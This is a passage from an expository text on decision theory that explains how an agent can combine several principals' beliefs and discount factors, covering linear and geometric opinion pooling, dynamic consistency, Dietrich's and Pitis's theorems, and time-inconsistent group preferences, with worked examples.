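### Contracts and public decisions

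Mongin's argument concerns an observer who has to judge what is good for society and needs reasons for that judgment. An agent under contract, by contrast, can settle a bet between Alice and Bob without judging that the bet is good for them, much as a stakeholder holds the money for two gamblers. Mongin separates the Pareto principle, which is about what people prefer, from the democratic principle that a decision is legitimate because the people made it. He thinks spurious unanimity is a problem for the democratic principle too, but does not call it into question. Principals who sign a contract are making a decision as well as expressing a preference.

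The full ex ante condition therefore suits principals who are free to refuse, know that they disagree, have no hidden evidence, and bear the results themselves. It is less suitable if one of them has hidden evidence, such as from having already looked in the cake box, or if the bet destroys something that belongs to a third party. The no-betting criterion is a natural safeguard when someone manages other people's money, because an outsider can apply its second test without knowing what anyone believes.

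A government that decides on nuclear power or war makes one choice for everybody. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler consider averaged utilities and beliefs appropriate for such collective decisions, but not very relevant to trades that people can make for themselves. Citizens who dislike a collective decision usually cannot opt out, so the policy doesn't have to look good to them under their own forecasts, and the planner owes them a justification that doesn't depend on contradictory beliefs. The evidence behind people's opinions then matters more than the opinions themselves, and Pivato and Tchouante's separation of values from forecasts fits this task better than an automatic average.

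Whether a robot should carry out a bet between the people it serves can depend on whether they agreed to its terms. If Alice and Bob hire the robot and negotiate its terms, their bet is part of what they hired it to carry out. But if a hospital installs the same robot to serve patients who never agreed to any terms, it has no contract with them to honour, and two patients' willingness to accept a bet is a poor reason to give one of them less care.

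## Group beliefs that stay consistent as information arrives

An agent that refuses to settle its principals' bets still needs a forecast, and it can get one by averaging their probabilities. At any moment, the agent is then an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. But if it averages their updated probabilities each time they learn something, it can change its mind in ways that no rational individual would.

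Dietrich shows this by extending the duel example. The second man could win because he is the stronger fighter or because he has a better weapon.

| | First man is stronger | Second man is stronger | Second man has a better weapon | Value of the duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Second man | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Average of the two | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.75 |

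The averaging agent calls off the duel. Both men then learn that the second man doesn't have a better weapon. By Bayes' rule, the first man now gives the two remaining states probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06, and the second man gives them 0.50 each. The new averages are 0.72 and 0.28, which make the duel worth about −0.19, so the agent still refuses. If the agent had instead applied Bayes' rule to its earlier averages for these states, 0.50 and 0.10, it would have got 0.83 and 0.17. The duel would then have been worth about 0.08, and the agent would have allowed it.

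The two methods differ in how much weight they give each man. The first man had given the news a probability of 0.9, and the second 0.3. Updating the old average therefore gives the first man three quarters of the weight, so the result is 0.75 × 0.94 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.83. Averaging the men's updated probabilities gives each man a weight of one half again.

Averaging people's probabilities and then updating on new information usually gives a different result from updating first and then averaging. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, give a theorem that Albert Madansky proved in 1964. With two people and fixed weights, the two orders give the same probability for a proposition only if one person has all the weight, both gave the information the same probability before learning it, or both agree about the proposition after learning it.

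### What inconsistency costs

Dynamic consistency means that a plan judged best today is still judged best when the time comes to carry it out. The agent that keeps taking new averages does not have this property. Before the news, its own probabilities give the plan "hold the duel only if the second man has no better weapon" a value of 0.50 × 0.5 − 0.10 × 2 = 0.05, which is better than calling off the duel. But when the men learn that there is no better weapon, the agent values the duel at −0.19 and abandons the plan, wasting anything it has spent on preparations. Dietrich adds that people may be able to manipulate such a group by delaying information.

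Elkin and Pettigrew point out a legal difficulty that arises when pooling and updating don't commute. Suppose a company's product injures someone, and the board is liable if its collective probability of harm was above some threshold. The verdict can then depend on whether the court first pools the board members' probabilities or first updates them on the evidence.

An inconsistent group can also lose money for certain. In *Groupthink*, Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) imagine a company whose board cares only about expected profit and acts on the average of its members' probabilities. Half the board gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory a 1/3 chance. The other half reverses these probabilities. Everyone considers the two outcomes independent.

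A broker offers the company a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Both halves of the board put the chance at 5/9, which makes the bet worth about $20,560, so the company buys it. A year later, the anvil factory fails. The broker then offers a bet that costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. One half of the board puts the chance of this at 2/3 and the other at 1/3. The average is 1/2, which makes the bet worth $18,500, so the company buys again. It has paid $38,000 and will get back $37,000 whether or not the balloon factory succeeds. If the anvil factory had succeeded, the broker would have sold a bet on the balloon factory's success at the same price, with the same result. The broker could not have been sure of profiting from any single member of the board, because each member would have refused one of the two possible follow-up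 bets.

### Geometric pooling

One remedy is to use a different kind of average, called geometric pooling. For each state, the agent raises each principal's probability to the power of that principal's weight and multiplies the results. It then rescales these products so that they add up to 1. With two principals and equal weights, each state's value before rescaling is the square root of the product of the two probabilities.

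Before the news about the weapon, this gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.12 and 0.37 to the three states of the duel. After the news, the two remaining states have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, whether the agent pools first or updates first. The duel is then worth about 0.01, so the agent lets it go ahead.

The order doesn't matter because the pool depends only on ratios. The first man thinks he is 17 times as likely as his opponent to be the stronger fighter, while the second man thinks the two are equally likely. The news rules out the third state but leaves both ratios unchanged, so the group's ratio stays at √(17 × 1), or about 4.1. If the agent instead takes a new linear average, its ratio drops from 5 to 2.6.

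The same reasoning covers news that makes some states less likely without ruling any out, such as a weather forecast. Principals who agree on how probable the forecast would be in each state all multiply that state's probability by the same factor. If the weights add up to 1, the geometric pool changes by this factor too, so updating before pooling gives the same result as updating afterward. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) calls rules with this property "externally Bayesian", a term it credits to Madansky. Genest proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain regularity conditions, only geometric pooling has this property.

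Geometric pooling protects the company from the broker, but only by overriding a probability that the whole board agrees on. It gives each of the four combinations of success and failure a probability of 1/4. The chance that exactly one factory succeeds is then 1/2, so the company turns down the first bet, although every member puts the chance at 5/9 and wants to buy. Russell and colleagues prove that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable, because no rule based on two people's current probabilities can treat both people alike, give the same result whether it pools before or after updating, and always adopt a probability that they agree on.

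### Dietrich's theorem

Dietrich considers rules that turn the principals' expected-utility preferences into an expected-utility preference for the group. The principals' utilities are fixed, but their beliefs can be anything that leaves at least one state that everyone considers possible. There are three conditions:

1. *Bayesian updating*: when everyone learns that an event has happened, the group's new preferences are its old preferences conditional on that event.
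2. *Minimal Pareto*: if all the principals have the same probabilities for everything, and all are indifferent between two options, so is the group.
3. *Continuity*: small changes in the principals' preferences do not make the group's preferences jump.

If there are at least three states, a rule meets these conditions exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, up to a constant, and the group's probabilities are a geometric pool of the principals' probabilities. The belief weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

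The second condition is very weak because it applies only when the principals all have the same beliefs. It therefore never requires the group to respect an agreement that comes from conflicting beliefs, or even a probability that the principals agree on for conflicting reasons.

The proof starts by supposing everyone learns that the true state is either s or t. This leaves each principal's ratio between the two probabilities unchanged, and by the first condition it must leave the group's ratio unchanged too. Everyone's beliefs are now fully described by these ratios, so the group's ratio can depend only on the principals' ratios. Now take a third state, u. For each principal and for the group, the ratio of s to t equals the ratio of s to u times the ratio of u to t. The rule must therefore turn products of the principals' ratios into products of the group's. On a logarithmic scale, it must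 turn sums into sums, and the only continuous functions that do this are weighted sums. A weighted sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a weighted geometric mean. The minimal Pareto condition ensures that the same weights apply to every pair of states and that they add up to 1.

The result for utilities follows from Harsanyi's theorem. Learning changes beliefs but not utilities, so the first condition implies that the group's utilities cannot depend on anyone's beliefs. We can therefore derive them by assuming that the principals share all their beliefs, in which case Harsanyi's theorem applies.

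The theorem fails with only two states, because linear pooling also meets the conditions. Any news that rules out one of the two states makes everyone certain of the other, so pooling before updating gives the same result as pooling after. With a single state, there is no uncertainty about the state, and Dietrich's theorem reduces to Harsanyi's.

Dietrich conjectures that the first condition cannot be combined with the stronger Pareto condition of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, which covers all options whose probabilities the principals agree on. A continuous rule that met both conditions would have to pool beliefs both linearly and geometrically, which it could do only by copying one principal's beliefs.

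### Vetoes and the division into states

A geometric pool gives a state zero probability if any principal with a positive weight does, however confident the others are. Very small probabilities have a similar effect. If Alice puts the chance of hail at 1 in 10,000 and Bob puts it at 1/2, then with equal weights their linear average is about 25 percent, but their geometric pool is about 1 percent.

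This veto can be useful when someone has private evidence. If Bob alone has looked in the box and seen a green cake, his probability for a red one is zero, so the pool's probability becomes zero too. Dietrich shows that when one principal learns an event privately, a geometric pool updates as if everyone had learned it, provided that every principal has a positive weight. But Bob's zero has the same effect on the pool if he has seen nothing and is merely stubborn. The pool also makes poor use of private evidence that is inconclusive. Suppose Bob alone hears a forecast that is four times as likely before a dry afternoon as before a wet one. His odds of dry weather quadruple, but with equal weights the group's odds only double.

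The result also depends on how one divides the possibilities into states. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two people both give "no rain" a probability of 1/2. One gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and the other does the reverse. If the states are "rain" and "no rain", their geometric pool gives "no rain" 50 percent. If heavy and light rain are separate states, it gives "no rain" about 51.5 percent. Whether the company buys the first bet also depends on the division. If the only states were "exactly one factory succeeds" and "any other result", the pool would give "exactly one factory succeeds" a probability of 5/9, and the company would accept the bet.

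Dietrich replies that an ideal rational agent works with one fixed set of states that includes every relevant detail, so the question doesn't arise for it. Real groups have to choose their states, but Dietrich argues that linear pooling doesn't protect them either, because people tend to revise their own probabilities when someone points out finer distinctions.

Linear pooling has a further problem when the principals' utilities differ, because the group's choice can depend on how finely the outcomes are described. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two friends who don't know whether a film is a nature documentary or a heist story. They like different kinds, and each gives the kind he likes a probability of 3/4 and a utility of 3, and the other kind a utility of −5. Going to the cinema is therefore worth 1 to each friend, and staying at home is worth 0. If a group agent treats going to the cinema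 as a single outcome, it goes. If it separates the two kinds of film and averages the friends' probabilities and utilities, going is worth −1 and it stays at home. Matthias Hild showed in 2001 that such a group's preference can flip back and forth many times as the description becomes finer.

Neither kind of average treats agreement as extra evidence. In an example from David Christensen, two equally qualified doctors are 97 and 96 percent sure of a dose. Both methods give about 96.5 percent, but Christensen thinks the second opinion should make the first doctor more confident. Baccelli and Stewart, in *Support for geometric pooling*, examine an observer who treats the principals' opinions as evidence. They find that the observer's conclusions match a geometric pool only under restrictive conditions, including a prior that everyone shares. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026),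 a linear pool of different well-calibrated forecasts is generally not well calibrated.

### Current opinions and track records

A group can be dynamically consistent and still fail to learn which of its members predicts well. In the repeated coin tosses, Alice expects 70 percent heads and Bob expects 50 percent. With equal weights, their geometric pool gives heads a probability of 60.4 percent on the first toss and still gives 60.4 percent after 10,000 tosses, even if 7,000 landed heads. The pool is equivalent to a Bayesian who began certain that the coin has a 60.4 percent chance of landing heads, so no evidence can change its forecast.

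*(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (Yang, 2024) argues on these grounds that pooling and updating should not always commute. Suppose Alice gives a 90 percent chance of no disease outbreak and a 10 percent chance of a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. Both then learn that there is an outbreak, so Alice becomes certain that it is mild and Bob remains certain that it is severe. Someone who knows only their current opinions, and has no other reason to favour either person, should give each possibility a 50 percent chance. But someone who remembers that Alice thought an outbreak unlikely has a reason to side with Bob. An agent that averaged their priors equally and then updated would give a severe outbreak a probability of about 91 percent.

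Yang proposes that pooling beliefs before updating must give the same result as updating first only if the experts agreed beforehand on the probability of every state that the news rules out, in which case the news is no evidence about who predicts better. For a group that satisfies the sure-thing principle and two conditions on unanimity, this weaker requirement leads to linear pooling, whereas requiring the same result in every case makes one expert a dictator. Dietrich avoids the dictator because his minimal Pareto condition is weaker than Yang's. Yang requires the group to respect every preference shared by experts with the same utilities, and geometric pooling can violate this requirement.

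Howard Raiffa showed in 1968 that for linear pooling to agree with Bayes' rule, each person's new weight must be proportional to their old weight times the probability they gave to the news, unless the news leaves everyone in agreement. Pettigrew (2016), in *On the accuracy of group credences*, accepts this reweighting as a fair reward for reliability.

Julia Staffel objects that the changes in weight can be far too large. Suppose two pollsters, Nate and Ann, have been equally accurate throughout their careers. Ann gives a proposition 80 percent, Nate gives it 20 percent, and it turns out to be true. Their weights go from one half each to 0.8 for Ann and 0.2 for Nate. If Ann then gives another proposition 90 percent and Nate gives it 10 percent, the group gives it 74 percent. Pettigrew replies that one equally large success for Nate would make the weights equal again. He adds that a Bayesian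 who knows that a coin lands heads either 20 or 80 percent of the time makes the same jump after one toss, even if the previous 1,000 tosses were split evenly between heads and tails.

The comparison with the coin works if one of the two people must be right, as one of the two biases must be. But long careers of equal accuracy suggest that Nate and Ann are about equally good and that each makes mistakes. Raiffa's formula does not allow for this, so it is better suited to an agent that has to honour the terms its principals agreed to than to one that wants to measure their skill.

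The priority-shifting agent uses the same formula, so if its principals had identical utilities, its forecast would be the linear pool of their priors, updated by Bayes' rule. The forecast stays consistent because the agent acts as a single Bayesian that is unsure which principal's outlook Critch's hidden coin selected.

If the company's board used such an agent with equal starting weights, it would buy the first bet, as every member wishes. When the anvil factory failed, the half of the board that had given that failure a probability of 2/3 would have twice the weight of the half that had given it 1/3. With these weights, the agent would put the chance that the balloon factory fails at 4/9. The second bet would be worth about $16,400, less than its price of $18,000, so the agent would refuse it and avoid the certain loss.

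The priority-shifting agent would also allow the duel, both before and after the news, because it judges each man's prospects by his own beliefs.

| Agent (equal starting weights) | Value of the duel before the news | Value after the news |
|---|---|---|
| Averages current probabilities | −0.75 | −0.19 |
| Averages the priors once, then updates | −0.75 | 0.08 |
| Pools current probabilities geometrically | −0.74 | 0.01 |
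| Shifts priority between the two men | 0.48 | 0.63 |

Only the first of these agents is dynamically inconsistent. The second maximizes expected utility with a fixed prior. Anyone who thinks the men's agreement shouldn't count can use the second agent to get a forecast that rewards accuracy without settling the men's bet.

Dietrich's theorem does not cover the second and fourth agents, because it requires the group's preferences to depend only on the principals' current preferences. After the news, the first man gives the two remaining states probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06, and the second gives them 0.50 each. If the first man had reached the same probabilities after giving the news a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.9, his weight would be one quarter instead of three quarters, and the second agent would give the first man a 61 percent chance of being the stronger fighter instead of 83 percent.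 The men's current beliefs are the same in both cases, so a rule that depends only on those beliefs cannot give both answers. Dietrich notes that letting the weights in a linear pool vary with current preferences doesn't solve the problem, unless one person's beliefs get all the weight.

An agent that weights its principals by their track records needs a start date and initial weights. Principals can settle both when they sign a contract. A panel of scientists who have been publishing forecasts for decades has no obvious start date, and giving them equal weights in 1990 could lead to a quite different forecast today than giving them equal weights in 2020. A geometric pool with fixed weights gives the same forecast whichever date is chosen, as long as the scientists have all learned the same things since that date.

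## Principals who discount the future at different rates

The agent that averaged the duellists' beliefs abandoned its plan because of new information. An agent can also abandon its plan without new information, even when its principals agree on all the facts, just because some of them are more patient than others.

Economists usually measure patience by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. A principal with this discount factor values a unit of utility at δ if it comes one step from now, at δ² if it comes two steps from now, and so on. A stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … is therefore worth

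r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + …

A unit of reward ten steps away is worth about 0.35 today with a discount factor of 0.9, and about 0.001 with a discount factor of 0.5.

A principal with a constant discount factor δ doesn't change plans merely because time passes. Each time step multiplies the values of all later rewards by the same factor, 1/δ, so their order stays the same. An agent that adds up the utilities of two such principals with different discount factors can change plans merely because time passes.

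### Work and play

Pitis shows this with an agent that either works or plays each day. A day of play is worth 0.5 under one goal, which has a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3 under another, which has a discount factor of 0.9. The goals could belong to two principals or to one person, and the agent adds them up with equal weights.

| Plan | Value to the play goal | Value to the work goal | Total |
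|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |

Always playing is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1.00, and always working is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3.00. The best plan is to play on the first day and work from then on, which is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 = 3.20. Valued from the first day, play is worth more than work on that day (0.50 against 0.30), but less on the second day (0.25 against 0.27) and every day after.

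On the second day, the agent decides again with the same equal weights. It faces the same choice as on the first day, so it again prefers to play once and then work. This repeats every day. The agent always intends to start work the next day, but it plays forever and gets 1.00, the lowest total in the table.

Always playing is still Pareto optimal, because no other plan does as much for the play goal. But the agent was meant to weigh the goals equally, and it has served only one of them. If it also spends a little effort each evening preparing for the next day's work, and this slightly sets back both goals, the outcome is no longer Pareto optimal, because playing every day without preparing would serve both goals better.

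Foresight alone doesn't solve the problem. Today's choice doesn't affect what the agent can do tomorrow, so whatever it expects to do later, it gains 0.5 by playing today and only 0.3 by working. It could keep itself working by following the rule "work every day, but play forever after the first lapse", because a single lapse would end all its future work. Under that rule, however, today's action depends on what the agent did before.

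### Why the discount factors have to be equal

A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Most planning methods assume such a reward. Pitis asks when an agent can combine several principals' Markovian rewards into a single Markovian reward of its own, and imposes four requirements:

1. The principals and the aggregate all rank policies by expected utility.
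2. If every principal is indifferent between two policies, so is the aggregate.
3. The principals and the aggregate are dynamically consistent. If two policies start with the same action, the ranking before that action agrees with the ranking after it.
4. How the principals and the aggregate rank policies from a given state doesn't depend on when or how the agent reached that state.

If the principals' preferences vary enough, the four requirements are compatible only when all principals with a nonzero weight have the same discount factor.

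To see why, let Vᵢ be principal i's expected utility from today on and Vᵢ′ the expected utility from tomorrow on, as judged tomorrow. If today's reward is rᵢ, then

Vᵢ = rᵢ + δᵢVᵢ′

The aggregate meets the same requirements, so its utility has the same form, with some reward r and discount factor δ. By Harsanyi's theorem, the aggregate's utility is also a weighted sum of the principals' utilities. The fourth requirement makes the weights wᵢ the same tomorrow as today.

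Now take two policies that begin with the same action and differ only from tomorrow on. Let Dᵢ be the difference between them for principal i, as judged tomorrow. Today, that difference is worth δᵢDᵢ to the principal. One can therefore calculate the aggregate's difference today in two ways, by adding up the principals' differences today or by discounting the aggregate's difference tomorrow:

w₁δ₁D₁ + … + wₙδₙDₙ = δ(w₁D₁ + … + wₙDₙ)

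Moving everything to one side gives

w₁(δ₁ − δ)D₁ + … + wₙ(δₙ − δ)Dₙ = 0

This has to hold for every such pair of policies. If some pair differs only for Alice, all the terms except hers are zero, so either her weight is zero or her discount factor is δ. The same is true of every other principal who has such a pair.

In the example, the two policies could be "play again tomorrow, then work" and "work from tomorrow on". Judged tomorrow with equal weights, the first policy gains 0.5 for play and loses 0.3 for work relative to the second, so it is better by 0.2. Judged today, the gain is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the loss is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the first policy is worse by 0.02. A single positive discount factor can't produce this reversal, because multiplying the 0.2 gain by a positive number leaves it a gain.

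The equation closely resembles the one in Mongin's proof that an expected-utility aggregate must copy its principals' beliefs. Jackson and Yariv (2011) explain the similarity in *Collective Dynamic Choice*. Discount factors weight a principal's utilities at different dates, just as probabilities weight utilities in different states of the world.

### Weights that follow the discount factors

Pitis escapes the impossibility by dropping the fourth requirement for the aggregate while keeping it for the principals. The agent then has to multiply each principal's weight by that principal's discount factor after every step. After t steps, a principal who started with weight wᵢ has weight

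wᵢδᵢᵗ

The rule follows from the agent's original sum, which multiplies a reward that principal i receives after t steps by wᵢδᵢᵗ. An agent that keeps this factor continues to maximize that sum, whereas one that resets the weight to wᵢ at each step maximizes a different sum each time.

After one day of play, the weights in the example are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.68. The agent therefore starts work, as it planned. On the third day, the weights are 0.25 and 0.81, and working is worth 2.43, compared with 2.31 for playing that day and then working.

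This combined reward is not Markovian. The example has only one state, since the agent always chooses between the same two actions with the same consequences. A Markovian reward would assign one fixed number to play and another to work, so an agent that maximized it would have no reason to switch between them. But the best plan is to play on some days and work on others, so the agent has to remember something about the past.

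The agent needs to remember only one number per principal, that principal's current weight, rather than its whole history. After 20 days of choosing between two actions, there are about a million possible histories. Adding the weights to the state makes the reward Markovian again. Today's reward is the sum of the principals' rewards, each multiplied by that principal's current weight, and tomorrow's weights depend only on today's weights and the discount factors. An ordinary planning method can then solve the enlarged problem. If the discount factors are constant, the agent can track just the elapsed time and compute the weights from it. It needs to store the weights themselves if the discount factors depend on its actions or the states it visits.

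In *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, Alcalá (2016) derives the same rule for a group that jointly owns capital and decides how much to consume and save. If the members' weights always add up to 1, the group's discount factor is the weighted average of its members' factors. In the work and play example, the group's factor is 0.70 on the first day, 0.76 on the second and 0.81 on the third. It approaches 0.90, so the group becomes more patient even though each member's factor stays the same.

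### Shared and separate consumption

Economists had reached similar results before Pitis, under different assumptions. Jackson and Yariv consider people who all consume the same stream, as a household or a town might. In their example, a couple named Constantine and Patience have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 and otherwise identical tastes. If the couple add up their utilities, 10 units today are worth 20 and 15 units tomorrow are worth 15 × 1.3 = 19.5, so they take the 10 units. If both rewards come a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the 15. The couple show present bias, which means they are less patient about a delay that starts today than about the same delay starting later. Jackson and Yariv prove that any weighted sum has this bias if at least two people with positive weights discount differently but otherwise share the same tastes. If discount factors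 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the weight on a reward t steps away is 1/(1 + t). This pattern is called hyperbolic discounting, and psychologists often use it to describe individuals.

Their main theorem, published in 2015, assumes that the group's utility function is smooth and respects unanimous preferences, but not that it is a weighted sum. It also assumes that the group's ranking of two streams stays the same when both move to a later date, and does not depend on dates at which the streams are equal. Under these assumptions, the group's discount factor must be that of one of its members. If no two members have the same discount factor, the group's preferences are those of the member whose discount factor it shares.

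A change spread over three days shows why no compromise factor works. Suppose two people have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, their utility is proportional to consumption, and the group tries 0.7. Raise consumption by 0.49 today, cut it by 1.4 tomorrow, and raise it by 1 the day after. To someone with discount factor δ, the change is worth

0.49 − 1.4δ + δ² = (δ − 0.7)²

This is 0.04 for both people and zero for the group. If today's increase is 0.47 instead, each person gains 0.02 and the group loses 0.02, so the group rejects a change that both members want. The impatient member likes the early increase, and the patient member likes the late one. The same construction works against any discount factor other than 0.5 and 0.9. (The numbers can be as small as one likes, so the change fits within any limits on consumption.)

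Majority voting does not help either. Jackson and Yariv give an example with three voters, with discount factors of 0, ½ and 1, and three streams that each last three days. Each entry in the table is the difference from a steady stream, in some small unit.

| Stream | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Voter with factor 0 | Voter with factor ½ | Voter with factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
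| First change | +1 | −6 | +6 | +1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Second change | +2 | −6 | +3 | +2 | −0.25 | −1 |

Majority preferences form a cycle here, because one majority prefers the first change to the steady stream, another prefers the second change to the first, and a third prefers the steady stream to the second change. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) describes a remedy that Nathaniel Beck proposed in 1978. If members whose tastes differ only in their discount factors vote only on whose favourite plan to follow, the plan of the member with the median discount factor wins. However, this vote excludes almost every possible stream, including some that a majority would prefer to the winner.

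Zuber's *The aggregation of preferences* (2011) makes weaker assumptions about individuals, who may consume different things and need not discount at a constant rate or even add up utilities over time. Zuber proves that a social ranking satisfying the Pareto principle can be time consistent and independent of history only if each person's utility is additive over time and the ranking is a weighted sum of these utilities. The ranking can also be stationary, meaning that it doesn't change when all consumption streams start later, only if everyone has the same constant discount rate. Zuber considers it unlikely that real preferences meet these conditions.

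The theorems cover different agents. Jackson and Yariv's result applies to a robot that chooses one temperature for the whole house, where nobody can receive anything separately. Zuber's applies to a robot that can give Alice more without giving Bob more. Pitis's agent chooses policies in a world that involves chance, and its principals may care about any feature of the states it passes through. Pitis's equation gives much the same result as Jackson and Yariv's theorem, which they state in terms of a dictator. If all the discount factors differ, at most one principal can have a nonzero weight.

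### Consistent plans or a consistent ranking

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that Jackson and Yariv's title, which speaks of "the necessity of time inconsistency", claims too much. They separate three properties:

- *Time consistency*: another name for dynamic consistency.
- *Time invariance*: the agent ranks future streams in the same way on every date.
- *Stationarity*: on any one date, delaying two streams by the same amount doesn't change their ranking.

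Yoram Halevy noted in 2015 that any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third. A single person with a constant discount factor has all three, so they are easy to confuse. A group that gives weight to people with different discount factors cannot be stationary, so it cannot be both time consistent and time invariant. Millner and Heal argue that Jackson and Yariv find that such a group must be time inconsistent because they implicitly assume time invariance.

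Constantine and Patience can therefore keep their plans if they let their weights change. On the first day, they prefer 15 units on the third day to 10 units on the second. If their weights are equal again on the second day, they take the 10 units. If the weights are instead their discount factors, 0.5 and 0.8, the 10 units are worth 13 and the 15 units 13.35, so they wait as planned. Millner and Heal proved that multiplying each principal's weight by that principal's discount factor is the only way to make a weighted sum of discounted utilities time consistent. Pitis later derived the same rule for agents that act under uncertainty.

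The distinction between stationarity and time consistency also affects how to interpret the experimental evidence. In a laboratory experiment, Jackson and Yariv asked subjects to choose streams of payments for other people, with a different colour of token for each date. A recipient with a discount factor of 0.9 got 1 cent for a blue token, 0.9 cents for a red one and 0.81 cents for a grey one. Three quarters of the subjects showed a present bias, and fewer than 2 percent satisfied Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency. Millner and Heal reply that the subjects made only one-off choices, and that a test of time consistency would have to ask them to choose again after the first date had passed. The experiment therefore shows that people who choose for a group with different discount factors violate stationarity, as any non-dictatorial weighted sum does.

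Millner and Heal find better evidence in a 2014 study of household spending by Abi Adams and colleagues. The study's data clearly did not fit a model in which households have one discount factor and constant weights, but often fitted one in which each spouse's weight follows their own discount factor. Adams and colleagues saw this as a source of inconsistency in households, while Millner and Heal would expect it from couples who stick to a joint plan.

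### The first day's preferences

The drawback of consistency is that an agent that follows the rule carries out the plan that was best on its first day, whatever its principals would agree to later. After ten days, work has 357 times the weight of play. If the agent had started ten days later with equal weights, it would have spent that day playing. The starting date therefore matters as much as it does for an agent that weights its principals by their track records.

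The most patient principal eventually has almost all the weight, even if the others are only slightly less patient. With discount factors of 0.96 and 0.95, the ratio of the weights grows tenfold about every 220 steps. Frank Ramsey suggested in 1928 that the most patient people would end up with all of society's capital and everyone else would live at subsistence level. Pakhnin points out that the efficient plan can be extreme when people consume separately, because the less patient people's consumption tends to zero. When they share one consumption stream, no one is left without consumption, but the most patient principal increasingly decides how much to save.

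The impatient principal knowingly agreed to this bargain because, on the first day, they valued a small immediate gain more than avoiding a large loss later. Whether their agreement settles the matter depends on whether they are still bound by it when the loss comes, and Millner and Heal use two stories to show that this can vary from case to case.

In the first story, the twins Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday, and a planner gives each of them half. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient, so ten years later Ada has spent much more of her share. A time-invariant planner ignores the past, treats their claims as equal, and gives Ada some of Bertha's savings to make their remaining wealth equal. For example, suppose each twin receives $1 million that earns no interest, and her utility is the logarithm of her spending. If the annual discount factor is 0.90 for Ada and 0.97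 for Bertha, Ada has about $349,000 left after ten years and Bertha has $737,000, so the planner moves $194,000 from Bertha to Ada. Most people would think this unfair, and if Bertha expected it, she would have less reason to save. A time-consistent planner would not make the transfer.

Millner and Heal explain the difference by whether the planner counts past utility. Letting the weights follow the discount factors is equivalent to keeping the weights fixed and adding up each person's utility since the start, so Ada's ten good years count in her total. Nobody can tell from the twins' choices whether they care about their past in this way, because no choice they make can change it.

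In the second story, a nation discovers an oil field that will last for generations. Citizens differ in how much they care about their descendants, and each generation decides how much oil to extract. The people who made the first plan are dead by the time later generations would carry it out. Millner and Heal think it more realistic to expect each generation to weigh its own members' opinions afresh, so that the nation's plans change over time. They present this as a prediction and do not argue that nations should behave this way. A planner who added up the lifetime utilities of everyone who will ever live could still be time consistent.

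Pakhnin describes a proposal by Tangren Feng and Shaowei Ke, who require the planner to respect a preference only if all members of all generations share it. This lets the planner count future citizens directly. Suppose today's impatient citizens value a unit of consumption tomorrow at 0.5. Tomorrow's citizens will value it at 1, so a planner who gives them a weight of 0.3 values it at 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. With suitable weights for later generations, the planner can have a constant discount factor of 0.8. Feng and Ke prove that over a finite horizon, if citizens differ only in patience, the planner can use any discount factor above that of the least patient citizen without ignoring anyone. The planner is then time consistent, time invariant and stationary, but may overrule a preference that everyone alive today shares.

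### Letting old preferences fade

Pitis considers a compromise called historical discounting, in which past preferences still count, but less as they age. In a simple version for work and play, the agent takes a weighted sum of its preferences from every day so far. Each day's preferences give the two goals equal weight on that day and discount them from then on. Today's preferences have a weight of 1, yesterday's have a weight of h, which is a fraction, those of the day before have h², and so on.

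| How much yesterday's preferences count (h) | Days of play before work begins | Total by the first day's preferences | Play's share of the weight in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No end | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.5 | No end | 1.00 | 42% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 2.91 | 32% |
| 1 | 3 | 3.06 | 17% |
| Only the first day's preferences count | 1 | 3.20 | 0% |

The agent will ever start work only if h is above two thirds. When h is 0.8, it procrastinates for three days longer than the first day's plan allowed, but play permanently keeps about a third of the weight. If a new and more tempting kind of play appeared after a year, this agent might take it up, while the fully consistent agent would hardly change its behavior.

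A change of plan is not always a mistake, even if it makes the agent inconsistent and lets anyone who understands the agent exploit it. An agent that serves successive principals should perhaps expect the later ones to want something different, and they never agreed to the first principals' terms. The loss in the work-and-play example is harder to excuse, because the two goals never change and the agent makes the same plan every day without carrying it out. A designer can reduce this loss by letting the agent commit to a plan for a limited period. If it committed for ten days at a time, it would play on one day in ten.

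### Different forecasts and different patience

Pitis leaves principals with different beliefs to future work. The rule for them follows from the same reasoning as before. At the start, the agent maximizes a weighted sum of the principals' expected discounted utilities, each based on that principal's own prior. Consider a reward that principal j might receive after n steps, once the agent has taken the actions a and made the observations o. In the starting sum, this reward carries the principal's starting weight wⱼ, the discount δⱼⁿ, and the probability that the principal's prior gave to those observations. The principal's current weight is therefore

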